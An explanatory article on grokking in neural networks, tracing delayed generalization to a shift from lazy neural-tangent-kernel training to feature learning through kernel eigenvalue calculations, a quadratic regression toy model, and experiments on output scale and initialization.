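# Grokking as a transition from lazy kernel dynamics to feature learning

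## What do grokking, lazy training and feature learning mean?

Grokking is when a neural network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. When the network first fits the training examples, its performance on held-out test examples is still close to guessing. Much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps, its test performance rises to match its training performance. One family of theories attributes the delay to a change in how the network learns. In these theories, the network behaves early in training like a simpler model that can only recombine a fixed set of features. Such a model can memorize the training examples without finding the rule behind them. The network generalizes later because its features change slowly.

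A network is a function f(w, x) of an input x and many adjustable numbers w, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights w₀ and repeatedly moving them in the direction that most reduces the loss, which measures the error on the training examples. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Squared loss is the sum of the squared residuals, which are the differences between the network's outputs and their targets. Accuracy, a cruder measure, is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly.

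### Grokking on modular addition

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Modular addition has since become the standard case. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and the label is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 97, the label for 60 and 50 is 13, and there are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random share of these pairs and tests it on the rest.

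Power and colleagues fed in each equation as a string of separate symbols. Later experiments often use one-hot vectors, lists of p entries that are all zero except for a 1 marking the number. Neither format encodes that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network has to learn how the numbers relate from the sums alone. A random guess is right about 1% of the time.

With 30% of the table for p = 97 as training data, *Exploring Grokking* (2024) recorded 100% training accuracy after about 200 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other sums, surged only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw the same shape with p = 113, where a one-layer transformer generalized after roughly 10,000 passes through its data. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Lyu, Jin and colleagues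 (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, used a plain two-layer network and plain gradient descent, and needed a million steps just to fit the training sums, then about ten times as many before test accuracy jumped. (The most famous plot, from Power and colleagues, actually shows modular division. There, training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps and validation accuracy took close to a million.)

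Grokking depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found this on another table, the composition of permutations of five objects. With 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tend to rise together, and there is little or no grokking.

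All these figures are accuracies. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) instead defines grokking as training loss falling much earlier than test loss, because gradient descent follows the loss, not the accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy may still have plenty left to fit. Suppose the right answer has target 1 and gets an output of 0.6, while every other answer has target 0 and gets less than 0.6. The network classifies that example correctly, but a residual of size 0.4 remains and continues to change the weights.

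### The linearized network and its kernel

As long as the weights stay near their starting point, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, which measures how strongly that weight affects the output for input x. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w. In effect, the gradient entries are fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes to the output.

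The neural tangent kernel (NTK) records how similar two inputs look through these features:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. At finite width it generally changes, and one can recompute it from the current weights at any point in training.

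Training the linearized network with squared loss amounts to kernel regression, for a reason that takes only a few lines. Each gradient step changes the weights by a sum of the training examples' gradients, each multiplied by that example's residual. However many steps there are, the total change is therefore some combination Σ cᵢ ∇f(w₀, xᵢ) over the training inputs xᵢ. Putting this into the expansion gives

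f(x) = f(w₀, x) + Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

so the prediction for a new input is its starting value plus a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Squared loss drives the residuals to zero, which fixes the coefficients through the linear equations Kc = y − f₀, where K now stands for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, y for the labels and f₀ for the initial outputs. If the matrix is invertible there is exactly one solution. That solution is kernel regression with the initial NTK, without regularization. Other losses also yield a linear model in the weights, though not this formula, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Kumar and colleagues note that a real network eventually drifts away from its linearization.

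A network trains lazily when its outputs change enough to fit the data while its gradients stay nearly constant. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term and showed that the scale of the model can produce this behaviour even without infinite width.

The smallest possible example, f = a·b·x, has two weights and one input. Its gradient is (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)xx′. Let the only training example be x = 1 with target 1, and let b start at 0, so that the initial output is zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a² − b² never changes, and training stops when ab = 1. If a starts at 10, b only needs to reach about 0.1, and a² + b² goes from 100 to 100.02. This is lazy training, because the output has gone from 0 to 1 while the kernel has barely changed. If a starts at 1, a² + b² grows from 1 to 2.24, and the linearization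 fails. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for two-layer linear networks with any number of inputs and hidden units. With a single input the kernel can only change in size, but in larger networks it can also change in shape, which is what matters for generalization.

The word "lazy" is slightly misleading. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that each hidden neuron in a very wide network barely moves, but the combined movement of all of them does not vanish.

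### Why a kernel learns some patterns before others

An eigenvector of the kernel matrix K over the training set is a pattern of values, one per example, that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, written μ because λ will stand for weight decay. Under the linearized dynamics, the vector r of residuals obeys dr/dt = −Kr, so the part of r along an eigenvector shrinks as e^(−μt), and patterns with large eigenvalues disappear from the error first. Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 for a batch of 512 handwritten digits. The first pattern is nearly constant across the images, so a lazy network corrects its overall offset about forty times faster than it fits the next pattern.

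Large-eigenvalue patterns also need fewer examples. This is related to implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. For example, many values of u and v satisfy 2u + v = 5, but gradient descent from u = v = 0 ends at u = 2, v = 1, the solution with the smallest norm, √(u² + v²). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes this as the standard behaviour of gradient descent on least-squares problems. In the linearized network, training therefore finds the fit closest to the initial weights.

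Producing a function of unit size along a direction with eigenvalue μ takes a weight change of about 1/√μ, so functions with small eigenvalues need large changes. If the true rule is one of them and examples are few, some function that needs a smaller change will fit the same training points, and gradient descent on the linearized network will settle on that function instead. Training error is then zero, but test error is high. More examples rule out these alternatives until the true rule is the fit that needs the smallest weight change.

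Kumar and colleagues put the number of examples needed at roughly 1/μ, drawing on theories of kernel regression such as *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). The kernel's bias toward certain functions is usually called spectral bias. With D input dimensions, the NTK needs on the order of Dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, so a quadratic rule at D = 100 takes something like 10,000 examples. Two-layer networks that adapt their features can learn such rules from on the order of D examples, at least when each training step uses fresh data.

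### The rich regime and some terms for later

In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the gradients change substantially during training, and the kernel changes with them. For example, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer that had grokked modular addition and found that it represented each number by sines and cosines at five main frequencies, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. The network had to learn this circular structure because one-hot inputs don't contain it. When they removed those frequencies, performance fell to chance.

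Feature learning usually improves performance, but not always. The lecture notes *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describe linearized networks as significantly less powerful than fully trained ones, and Chizat and colleagues found that image classifiers performed worse the lazier their training was.

The theories in later sections also use the weight norm, which is the norm just defined, taken over all the weights of the network. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) centres a rival explanation of grokking on it. Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the squared weight norm to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero, sometimes very slowly. In the modular addition experiment of Lyu and colleagues, the learning rate η was 0.002 and λ was 0.0001, so decay alone would take about 3.5 million steps to halve the weights.

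A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. The toy network f = abx has L = 2, since doubling both weights quadruples the output. Many networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are also homogeneous. Scaling up all the weights of a homogeneous classifier increases the size of its scores but doesn't change its decisions. The margin is therefore measured with the weights scaled to a fixed norm. It is the smallest score on any training point, counting scores on the correct side as positive and those on the wrong side as negative. For example, a classifier whose weights have norm 1 and that scores 2 and 0.5 on two positive examples and −1.2 on a negative one has margin 0.5.

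### The hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks because it starts out lazy and only later becomes rich. At first it approaches the kernel regression solution for its initial features, which lowers the training loss but generalizes badly. Later its features adapt to the task, and the test loss falls too. They expect this delay when three conditions hold. First, the leading eigenvectors of the initial NTK must align poorly with the labels, since otherwise the lazy solution would already generalize. Second, the training set must be large enough for the network to find the rule eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together from the start. Third, training must begin in the lazy regime, because a network that learns features immediately should not generalize late.

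Three papers gave related accounts in October and November 2023, apparently independently: those by Kumar and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, and *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* by Xu and colleagues. The paper by Kumar and colleagues cites neither of the other two. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) cites all three together as the theoretical basis for treating grokking as a transition from lazy to rich learning.

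Researchers still disagree about how widely this account applies. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) builds on it but rejects the idea of an abrupt switch, reporting that features change slowly throughout training. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) finds that other training settings could confound the effect of the laziness parameter in its experiments, and concludes that the lazy-to-rich explanation has limited applicability. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) claims the first quantitative theory linking the transition to delayed generalization. That claim seems too strong, because Lyu and colleagues had proved theorems about the timing of such a transition three years earlier. The paper also addresses the more specific question of what keeps features changing once the network fits the training data, which the three conditions leave open.

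## How can a network fit its data first and learn features later?

Kumar and colleagues give the clearest worked case, a small regression problem. They train a two-layer network on a fixed set of examples, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network's initial kernel and test loss have exact formulas, so we can see which functions the network fits first and which part of the error disappears last. Because this is regression rather than classification, all the results here concern loss, not accuracy.

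### The network and its target

The network has N hidden neurons and D input dimensions. Neuron j has its own weight vector wⱼ and responds to an input x with φ(wⱼ · x), where φ(h) = h + εh²/2. The output is the average response times the output scale α:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wⱼ · x)

The constant ε controls how curved each neuron's response is, and when ε = 0 the whole network is linear in x. Most two-layer networks also multiply each neuron's response by a trainable readout weight. Kumar and colleagues fix these weights at 1 because the network groks even when they aren't trained.

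The target is

y(x) = ½(β · x)²

for some fixed vector β. The entries of x are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/D, so a typical input has length close to 1. The calculations below give β a squared length of D, the convention that Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues use in a follow-up on the same model, *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024). This makes β · x a standard normal variable. The target depends on one direction out of D, and only on how far x lies along it, not on which side. Since x and −x always have the same target, no linear function of x correlates with it.

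Two summaries of the weights are enough to describe the network. One is the mean weight vector w̄ = (1/N) Σ wⱼ. The other is the second-moment matrix M = (1/N) Σ wⱼwⱼᵀ, which records how the weight vectors spread over the input directions: for any direction u, uᵀMu is the average of (wⱼ · u)² over the neurons. Substituting φ into the network gives

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

so w̄ controls the linear part of the output and M the quadratic part. The network matches the target exactly when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε). For example, half the neurons could have the weight vector β/√(αε) and the other half its negative. Their linear responses cancel and their squared responses add up to the target. (If αε is below 1, these weights are longer than the initial ones, so the weight norm grows.) Learning features in this model means stretching M along β.

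### The initial kernel

The gradient of f with respect to wⱼ is (α/N)(1 + ε wⱼ · x)x. Taking inner products of these gradients at x and x′ and adding over the neurons gives the NTK. Leaving out a constant factor α²/N, which in the lazy regime only sets the speed of training, it is

K(x, x′) = (x · x′)[1 + ε w̄ · (x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′]

The kernel depends on the weights only through w̄ and M, just as the output does. At the start the weights are random, and in a very wide network w̄ is close to 0 and M is close to the identity matrix. The initial kernel is then

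K₀(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

Its eigenfunctions are the counterpart, over all possible inputs, of the eigenvectors over a training set. A function g is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ if averaging K₀(x, x′)g(x) over x gives back μg(x′). For g(x) = x₁, the first input coordinate, the squared term of the kernel averages to zero by symmetry and the other term gives x′₁/D, so μ = 1/D. For g(x) = x₁x₂ only the squared term survives. It contains 2ε²x₁x₂x′₁x′₂, and since x₁² and x₂² each average 1/D, μ = 2ε²/D². The remaining cases work the same way:

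| Functions | How many at D = 100 | Eigenvalue | Value at D = 100, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as x₁ | 100 | 1/D | 0.01 |
| The squared length ‖x‖² | 1 | (ε²/D)(1 + 2/D) | 0.00255 |
| All other quadratics, such as x₁x₂ | 5,049 | 2ε²/D² | 0.00005 |

The main text of the paper gives the last eigenvalue as 2ε/D², but the derivation in its appendix gives 2ε²/D². The misprint matters when ε is small. For example, Bordelon and colleagues plot a run with ε = 0.05, where it would make the eigenvalue twenty times too large.

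The target has a part in each of the two quadratic rows:

½(β · x)² = ½‖x‖² + ½[(β · x)² − ‖x‖²]

The first part is almost constant, because ‖x‖² is always close to 1, so learning it amounts to learning the target's average value. A kernel can do this from a few hundred examples. The second part contains everything about the direction β. At D = 100, it makes up about two thirds of the target's mean square (0.495 out of 0.75), but its eigenvalue μ is only 0.00005. A kernel needs about 1/μ examples, so learning this part takes about 20,000.

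That number is a scaling estimate, and it is somewhat pessimistic for this kernel. K₀ can only produce linear and quadratic functions, which have 5,150 coefficients in total at D = 100, so about that many noise-free examples would determine the target exactly if training ran long enough. By this count, ε affects how long the kernel takes more than how many examples it needs, but the number of examples still grows like D².

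A network that learns features needs to find only the 100 entries of β, so grokking should occur when the number of examples lies between order D and order D². The order-D estimate comes mainly from training on fresh examples, but Kumar and colleagues argued in a November 2023 version of the paper that it also holds when a network reuses a fixed training set. The final version omits that argument and the analysis behind it, which reappeared in the follow-up.

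The number of training steps matters too. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) finds that a single large gradient step on appreciably fewer than D² examples does no better than random features on a target like this one, which has no linear part. It also finds that feature learning reduces the number of examples needed only for the part of the target that lies along directions the first layer has learned. The network therefore has to find β before it can learn the target from fewer examples.

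Width also changes what a lazy network can represent. In *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved that, for quadratic targets and purely quadratic neurons, full training can beat linearized training by an arbitrarily large factor when there are fewer neurons than input dimensions. With more neurons than dimensions, both reach zero error. So the wide network behind K₀ can represent the target even when it is lazy, but it needs more than a few hundred training examples to learn it.

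### Why the test loss rises before it falls

The error y − f is a quadratic function of x plus a linear one. Averaging its square over Gaussian inputs gives the test loss as a sum of three terms:

¼(‖β‖²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²‖w̄‖²/D

Here Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and the norm in the second term is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The first term is zero when M has the right overall size, whatever its shape. The second measures misalignment, the distance between the quadratic function the network computes and the one it should compute. The third is the power the network puts in linear functions, which adds to the test loss because there is no useful linear function to learn.

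At D = 100, a network that outputs zero everywhere has a test loss of 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.75. If M has the right size but is spread evenly over all directions, the first term vanishes and the second is still 0.495. The network then gets the average answer right but has no information about β, and only stretching M along β can remove the remaining loss.

Gradient descent starts with the linear functions, although they are useless here. Each example moves wⱼ by an amount proportional to

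(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))(1 + ε wⱼ · xᵢ)xᵢ

The 1 in the second bracket pushes every neuron the same way, so it moves w̄. Over infinitely many examples these pushes would cancel, since the target is uncorrelated with x. In a finite training set they don't quite cancel, and the network fits the chance correlations that remain. This easily lowers the training loss, because a linear function with 100 coefficients can fit any 50 labels exactly. K₀ also strongly favors linear functions. With ε = 0.5, their eigenvalue is 200 times that of the quadratic functions that carry the direction β.

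A one-dimensional example shows how fitting the training data can increase the error on other inputs. Suppose β = 1 and the only training example is x = 1, with target 0.5. The function f(x) = 0.5x fits it perfectly. But at x = −1 the target is still 0.5 and the function gives −0.5, so the squared error is 1. A network that outputs zero would have a squared error of only 0.25 there.

Kumar and colleagues plot the three terms during a run that groks. The linear term first drives the test loss up to a peak while the training loss falls. Around epochs 1,000 to 2,000, M begins to align with β. The misalignment term then falls, the linear term shrinks, and the test loss finally drops. They also report that the network and its linearized version have the same early dynamics, before the real network reaches a better solution. Adding momentum to gradient descent made the curves bumpier but did not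 change the order of events.

Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect, so some residuals remain to drive the later changes.

### How the features change

The other part of the update, ε(wⱼ · xᵢ)xᵢ, depends on the neuron. It lengthens wⱼ along directions in which inputs with large components, positive or negative, tend to get outputs that are too low. For this target, those are the inputs that lie far along β. Bordelon and colleagues found that, for small α and plentiful data, each weight vector's component along β initially grows like e^(3εt/2), while its other components grow like e^(εt/2). A random weight vector starts almost perpendicular to β, with a cosine of about 1/√D, or 0.1 at D = 100, so the faster growth takes time to have a visible effect.

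As M stretches, the kernel changes with it. Putting the exact solution M = ββᵀ/(αε) into the formula for K gives

K(x, x′) = (x · x′)[1 + (ε/α)(β · x)(β · x′)]

Under this kernel, (β · x)² is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 3ε/(αD), which is 0.015 for D = 100, ε = 0.5 and α = 1. The part of the target that depends on the direction β began with an eigenvalue of 0.00005, so feature learning has raised it about 300-fold, above the eigenvalue of the linear functions that came first. A kernel method with the final kernel could learn the target from on the order of D examples, but nobody could construct that kernel without already knowing β.

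At the output scale in the worked case, α = 1, a network cannot learn the full rule and stay lazy. Kumar and colleagues give a consistency check based on how far the weights must move. Near the lazy limit, the square of that distance is about yᵀK⁻¹y, which is large when the labels lie in weak directions of the kernel. In the worked case, learning the whole direction-dependent part with fixed features would take a squared weight change of about 0.495/0.00005 = 9,900 per neuron. The initial squared length of each weight vector is about 100, so the weights would have to move roughly ten times their initial length, and the first-order expansion would fail long before that.

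### Too few examples, enough, and too many

Kumar and colleagues trained the network on 50, 120 and 500 examples and decomposed the test loss each time.

With 50 examples the network fits its training set but never generalizes. Its final test loss is worse than a random guess's, and according to the decomposition, this is because power stays in the linear functions. With 120 examples the network groks. The linear power rises and then falls, and the test loss falls with it. With 500 examples the linear power stays low and reaches zero by the end, while training and test loss fall close together. Chance correlations between the target and x are weaker in a larger sample, so the linear part has less to fit.

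The argument about D and D² predicts this pattern, with grokking at an intermediate training-set size. However, these three runs do not show where the boundaries lie. The paper does not report the value of D for them, so we cannot tell how far 120 is above D or how far 500 is below D². Testing the scaling would require repeating the experiment at several values of D, with many more training-set sizes.

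### Variants of the model

Fixing the readout weights turns out not to matter much. When Kumar and colleagues train them as well, the initial kernel becomes

K₀(x, x′) = 2x · x′ + (3ε²/2)(x · x′)² + (ε²/4)‖x‖²‖x′‖²

The linear eigenvalue doubles to 2/D, and the eigenvalue of a generic quadratic such as x₁x₂ rises to 3ε²/D². At D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the two eigenvalues are 0.02 and 0.000075, so the preference for linear functions is slightly stronger than before. The three-term decomposition still holds if each neuron's readout weight multiplies its contribution to w̄ and M. The network still groks, and misalignment again falls late in training.

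They also tried targets that depend on two or three directions instead of one, and saw delayed generalization in both cases. (The formula that the paper prints for these targets is a plain sum of β₁ · x, β₂ · x and so on, which would be a linear function of a single direction. Presumably it lacks a square or some other nonlinearity.)

In a third set of runs, the target was a Hermite polynomial of degree 2, 3 or 4. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs, and those of degree 2 and 3 are z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Higher degrees required more training data, but the test loss still fell thousands of epochs after the training loss. The delay was therefore not limited to quadratic targets, which are known to be easier for gradient descent than cubic and higher ones.

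In all the Hermite runs, however, Kumar and colleagues changed the neurons along with the target, so that φ always contained the same polynomial that the network had to learn. The network therefore had the right form of function built in and only needed to find the direction. The experiments show that the delay persists when the degree changes, but they provide less evidence about targets whose form the neurons do not already contain.

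### The time of the transition

The kernel, its eigenvalues and the decomposition of the test loss are derived mathematically. They are exact for Gaussian inputs, though K₀ also requires a very wide network. The time at which the test loss falls is observed in experiments. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for it, and they leave open how much training time and how many samples are required. The decomposition holds throughout training for given w̄ and M, but it does not determine how they change.

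Bordelon and colleagues went some way towards the missing dynamics with dynamical mean field theory. This technique from statistical physics replaces a large number of interacting variables by a few random processes whose statistics have to agree with one another. It applies when D and the number of examples P grow together at a fixed ratio γ = P/D, while N stays fixed. For large γ they obtain

test loss − training loss ≈ (2α/(γN)) Σ ∫ Rⱼₖ(t, s) Cⱼₖ(t, s) ds

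with the sum over pairs of neurons and the integral over all earlier times s. R measures how much a push to the weights of neuron k at time s still affects neuron j at time t. C measures how strongly the error signals of the two neurons at those times are correlated. The gap exists because the network meets the same examples again and its earlier corrections to them persist. With fresh examples at every step, training and test loss would coincide and grokking would be impossible.

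The equations agreed well with simulations of two neurons in 3,500 dimensions, with 15 to 30 times as many examples as dimensions. Bordelon and colleagues call the result a closed-form expression for the gap, but this is true only in a limited sense, because R and C have no simple formulas and must be computed numerically by iteration. The expression also gives the size of the gap at a given moment, but not when the gap closes.

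They do derive one explicit time, for small α and large γ. Both losses start to fall at about

t = (2/(3ε)) ln(1/(αA₀))

where A₀ is the initial overlap between the weights and β. This follows from the exponential growth described above, since the overlap has to reach about 1/α before the output is large enough to matter. But in this regime the training and test losses fall together, so the formula applies where there is no grokking. Its setting also differs from that of the kernel calculation. With two neurons in 3,500 dimensions, M has rank at most two and is nowhere near the identity matrix, so K₀ is not the kernel from which that network starts. A derivation that begins at K₀ and ends with the length of the delay is still missing for this model.

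## What makes a network start out lazy?

Kumar and colleagues expect grokking only when training begins in the lazy regime. An experimenter can make a network start out lazy in several ways, the simplest of which is to multiply its output by a large number α. A model with a single weight is enough to explain why this works.

### Scaling the output

Let the model be

f(w) = α(w² − 1)/2

with no input, a starting weight of w = 1 and a target of 1. The output starts at 0 whatever α is. Its gradient is αw, so the tangent kernel is α²w². Training stops when f = 1, which happens at w² = 1 + 2/α, so the kernel grows by a factor of 1 + 2/α in total. At α = 1 it triples. At α = 100 it grows by only 2%, and at α = 0.01 it ends up 201 times as large as it began.

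A large α amplifies the effect of every weight change, so smaller changes are enough to reach the same target. The gradient of the model's output depends on the weights, so it barely changes if they barely move. Chizat and colleagues show that essentially any model with adjustable parameters, not just a neural network, will train lazily when α is large enough, as long as its output starts close to zero.

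That last condition matters because without the −1, raising α would make training less lazy. The model would be αw²/2, and at α = 100 its output would start at 50. Training would have to bring it down to 1, so w² would fall from 1 to 0.02 and the kernel would shrink by a factor of 50. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the network's initial output before scaling, and train α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)]. This also keeps training stable at the start when α is very large.

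They change the learning rate too. With a loss of half the squared residual, the output of the one-weight model moves at the speed

df/dt = ηα²w²(1 − f)

With the same learning rate η, training starts 10,000 times faster at α = 100 than at α = 1, and gradient descent at α = 100 becomes unstable unless η is below about 0.0002. Setting η = η₀/α² gives the same initial speed, η₀, for every α. The training curves then start out alike, so one can compare when the test loss falls at different values of α.

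Under this rule the weight moves at a speed proportional to 1/α, and the kernel grows at the relative rate 2η₀(1 − f)/α. If α is ten times as large, the output starts moving just as fast, but the kernel takes about ten times as long to change by the same percentage. This is how α could separate fitting from feature learning. But the one-weight model never reaches the feature-learning stage, because its residual is zero once f = 1. At α = 100, the kernel stops growing 2% above its initial value. A network that groks needs something to keep its weights moving, such as a part of the target that its initial features fit slowly.

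### Initialization, labels and width

Now let the weight start at σ instead of 1, and let the target be s. After subtracting the initial output, the model is α(w² − σ²)/2, and the kernel grows by a factor of

1 + 2s/(ασ²)

Larger outputs (α), larger initial weights (σ) and smaller labels (s) all make training lazier. Setting α = 100, σ = 10 or s = 0.01, with the other two at 1, gives 2% growth in each case.

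With squared loss, shrinking the labels is equivalent to scaling up the output. If a network f trains on the labels y/α, its residual is (αf − y)/α, so its loss is 1/α² times the loss of αf on the original labels. The weights follow the same path as they would with output scale α and a learning rate α² times smaller. Cross-entropy has no such equivalence, because its labels are categories.

The argument for initialization scale applies to homogeneous networks, whose output grows as the L-th power of the size of their weights. If the weights are written as w = σv, where v starts at the unscaled initial weights, the output is σ^L f(v, x). Gradient descent on w with learning rate η then moves v exactly as gradient descent on v with learning rate η/σ² would, so σ^L has the same role as α. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has L = 2, which gives the combination ασ². Doubling the initial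 weights of such a network has the same effect on laziness as multiplying α by four, and in a three-layer network the factor is eight.

Kumar and colleagues tested this combination on a two-layer network with the quadratic target from the previous section. Increasing σ had the same effect on the loss curves as increasing α, making grokking more dramatic. When they varied both, the final test loss and the relative weight change (the distance the weights moved divided by their initial norm) depended mainly on ασ². Choosing α in proportion to 1/σ² kept the amount of feature learning roughly constant. This relationship should be only approximate, because each neuron's response mixes a linear and a quadratic part, which scale with different powers of σ.

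Whether width makes a network lazy depends on how the network scales the sum of its neurons. A common convention divides the sum over N neurons by √N. Each neuron then only has to change by about 1/√N, or 1% when N = 10,000, to change the output by 1. If the network divides by N instead, as the one in the previous section does, each neuron has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so width alone does not make the network lazy.

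All these controls appear in one solvable model by Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to solve linear networks first. The model takes a single number x and has p neurons, with

f(x) = (x/Z) Σ aᵢbᵢ

and the target sx. Here Z is a fixed divisor, so 1/Z acts as the output scale. Let W₀ be the sum of the initial values of (aᵢ² + bᵢ²)/2, divided by Z. Nam and colleagues call W₀/s the weight-to-target ratio, and training is lazy when it is large. It follows from their exact solution that, if the output starts at zero, the kernel grows by a factor of

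√(1 + (s/W₀)²)

The toy network abx from the first section is the case p = Z = 1, and the formula reproduces the kernel growth found there. The formula also shows how width affects this growth. If every weight starts at 1 or −1, then W₀ = p/Z. For s = 1 and Z = √p, the kernel of a network with 10,000 neurons grows by 0.005%. For s = 1 and Z = p, it grows by 41% at any width.

This model explains laziness but not grokking, because it has only one number to learn. Once it fits one nonzero input, it fits them all, so no gap between training and test loss can appear.

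### Imbalance between layers

The product ασ² doesn't distinguish between layers, so it can be misleading. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) showed that two networks with the same overall scale can learn in different regimes if their layers start at different scales.

Their simplest model is a single linear neuron, f(x) = a(w · x), with a vector w of input weights and one readout weight a. When both layers have the same learning rate, gradient descent with very small steps conserves δ = a² − ‖w‖². Kunin and colleagues call an initialization upstream if δ is positive, balanced if it is zero and downstream if it is negative. The kernel is

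K(x, x′) = a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′)

Suppose that a and ‖w‖ start at 10 and 0.1, at 1 and 1, or at 0.1 and 10. Their product, which sets the size of the output, is 1 each time, but training differs:

- **Upstream (10 and 0.1).** The first term of the kernel dominates. Mostly w changes, which hardly affects that term, so training is lazy.
- **Balanced (1 and 1).** Both terms matter and both change, so training is rich.
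- **Downstream (0.1 and 10).** The network quickly adjusts the size of its output along the direction in which w already points. Only later does w turn towards the right direction, and the time this takes is proportional to |δ|. Training is lazy at first and rich after a delay.

The downstream delay is not yet grokking, because the training loss is delayed too. A single neuron that points in the wrong direction generally cannot fit the training data until it turns.

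In larger linear networks the shape matters too. Take 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and one output. If only the first layer learns, the network can reach any linear target while its kernel stays nearly constant. If only the last layer learns, the network can only recombine ten fixed functions of the input. For most targets that is not enough, so the first layer eventually has to change. (Nam and colleagues assign these two behaviours the other way round in an appendix, but the counting argument supports Kunin and colleagues.)

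In ReLU networks, an upstream initialization can produce very fast feature learning. The direction of a neuron's input weight vector w determines which inputs activate it, and if w has length 0.1, moving it by 0.1 can turn it a long way. Different examples then activate the neuron, which changes the kernel. Linear networks lack this mechanism because they have no activation patterns to change.

Kunin and colleagues checked this by training a wide two-layer ReLU network on data generated by a narrow one. A large overall scale made training lazy. At a small overall scale, upstream networks reached the lowest test loss, and their neurons lined up closely with those of the narrow network. With a downstream initialization, the neurons did not line up. The upstream networks changed many of their activation patterns while moving only a short distance in weight space. Relative weight change is therefore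 a less reliable measure of laziness, since the kernel can change a lot while the weights move very little.

An unbalanced initialization also sped up grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reducing the initial variance of the embedding, the layer that turns each number into a vector, significantly shortened the time to grokking, even though the embedding contains less than 6% of the parameters. A single scale σ for all the weights cannot describe this change, because it affects only one layer.

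### Experiments that vary only α

Kumar and colleagues varied α on five tasks without changing the initial weights. For two of the tasks, they used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size and applies weight decay separately.

| Task | Network and training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic regression | Two layers, gradient descent, squared loss, no weight decay | The delay in test loss grows with α and disappears when α is small |
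| Addition modulo 23 | Two layers, 100 hidden neurons, 90% of the 529 pairs, gradient descent with η = 100, squared loss, no weight decay | The delay grows with α and can vanish |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Set-up of Liu and colleagues, with enlarged initial weights | No delay at α = 0.0001 |
| Imitating a random "teacher" network | Layers of 5, 100, 100 and 5 units with tanh responses, AdamW | The delay in accuracy grows with α and vanishes when α is small |
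| Modular addition | One-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, cross-entropy, AdamW | Almost no delay at α = 0.15 |

The regression sweep is the clearest evidence because the network, data and optimizer are simple, the learning-rate rule suits squared loss and gradient descent, and the delay appears in the loss. Increasing α delays generalization up to a point and then prevents it, as the network approaches kernel regression with its initial features and ends with a poor test loss.

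On MNIST, Liu and colleagues produced grokking by increasing the initial weight norm. Kumar and colleagues eliminated the grokking without changing that norm, which suggests that the norm mattered because it made training lazy. The value α = 0.0001 is less extreme than it looks, because in a two-layer network it would offset a hundredfold increase in the initial weights.

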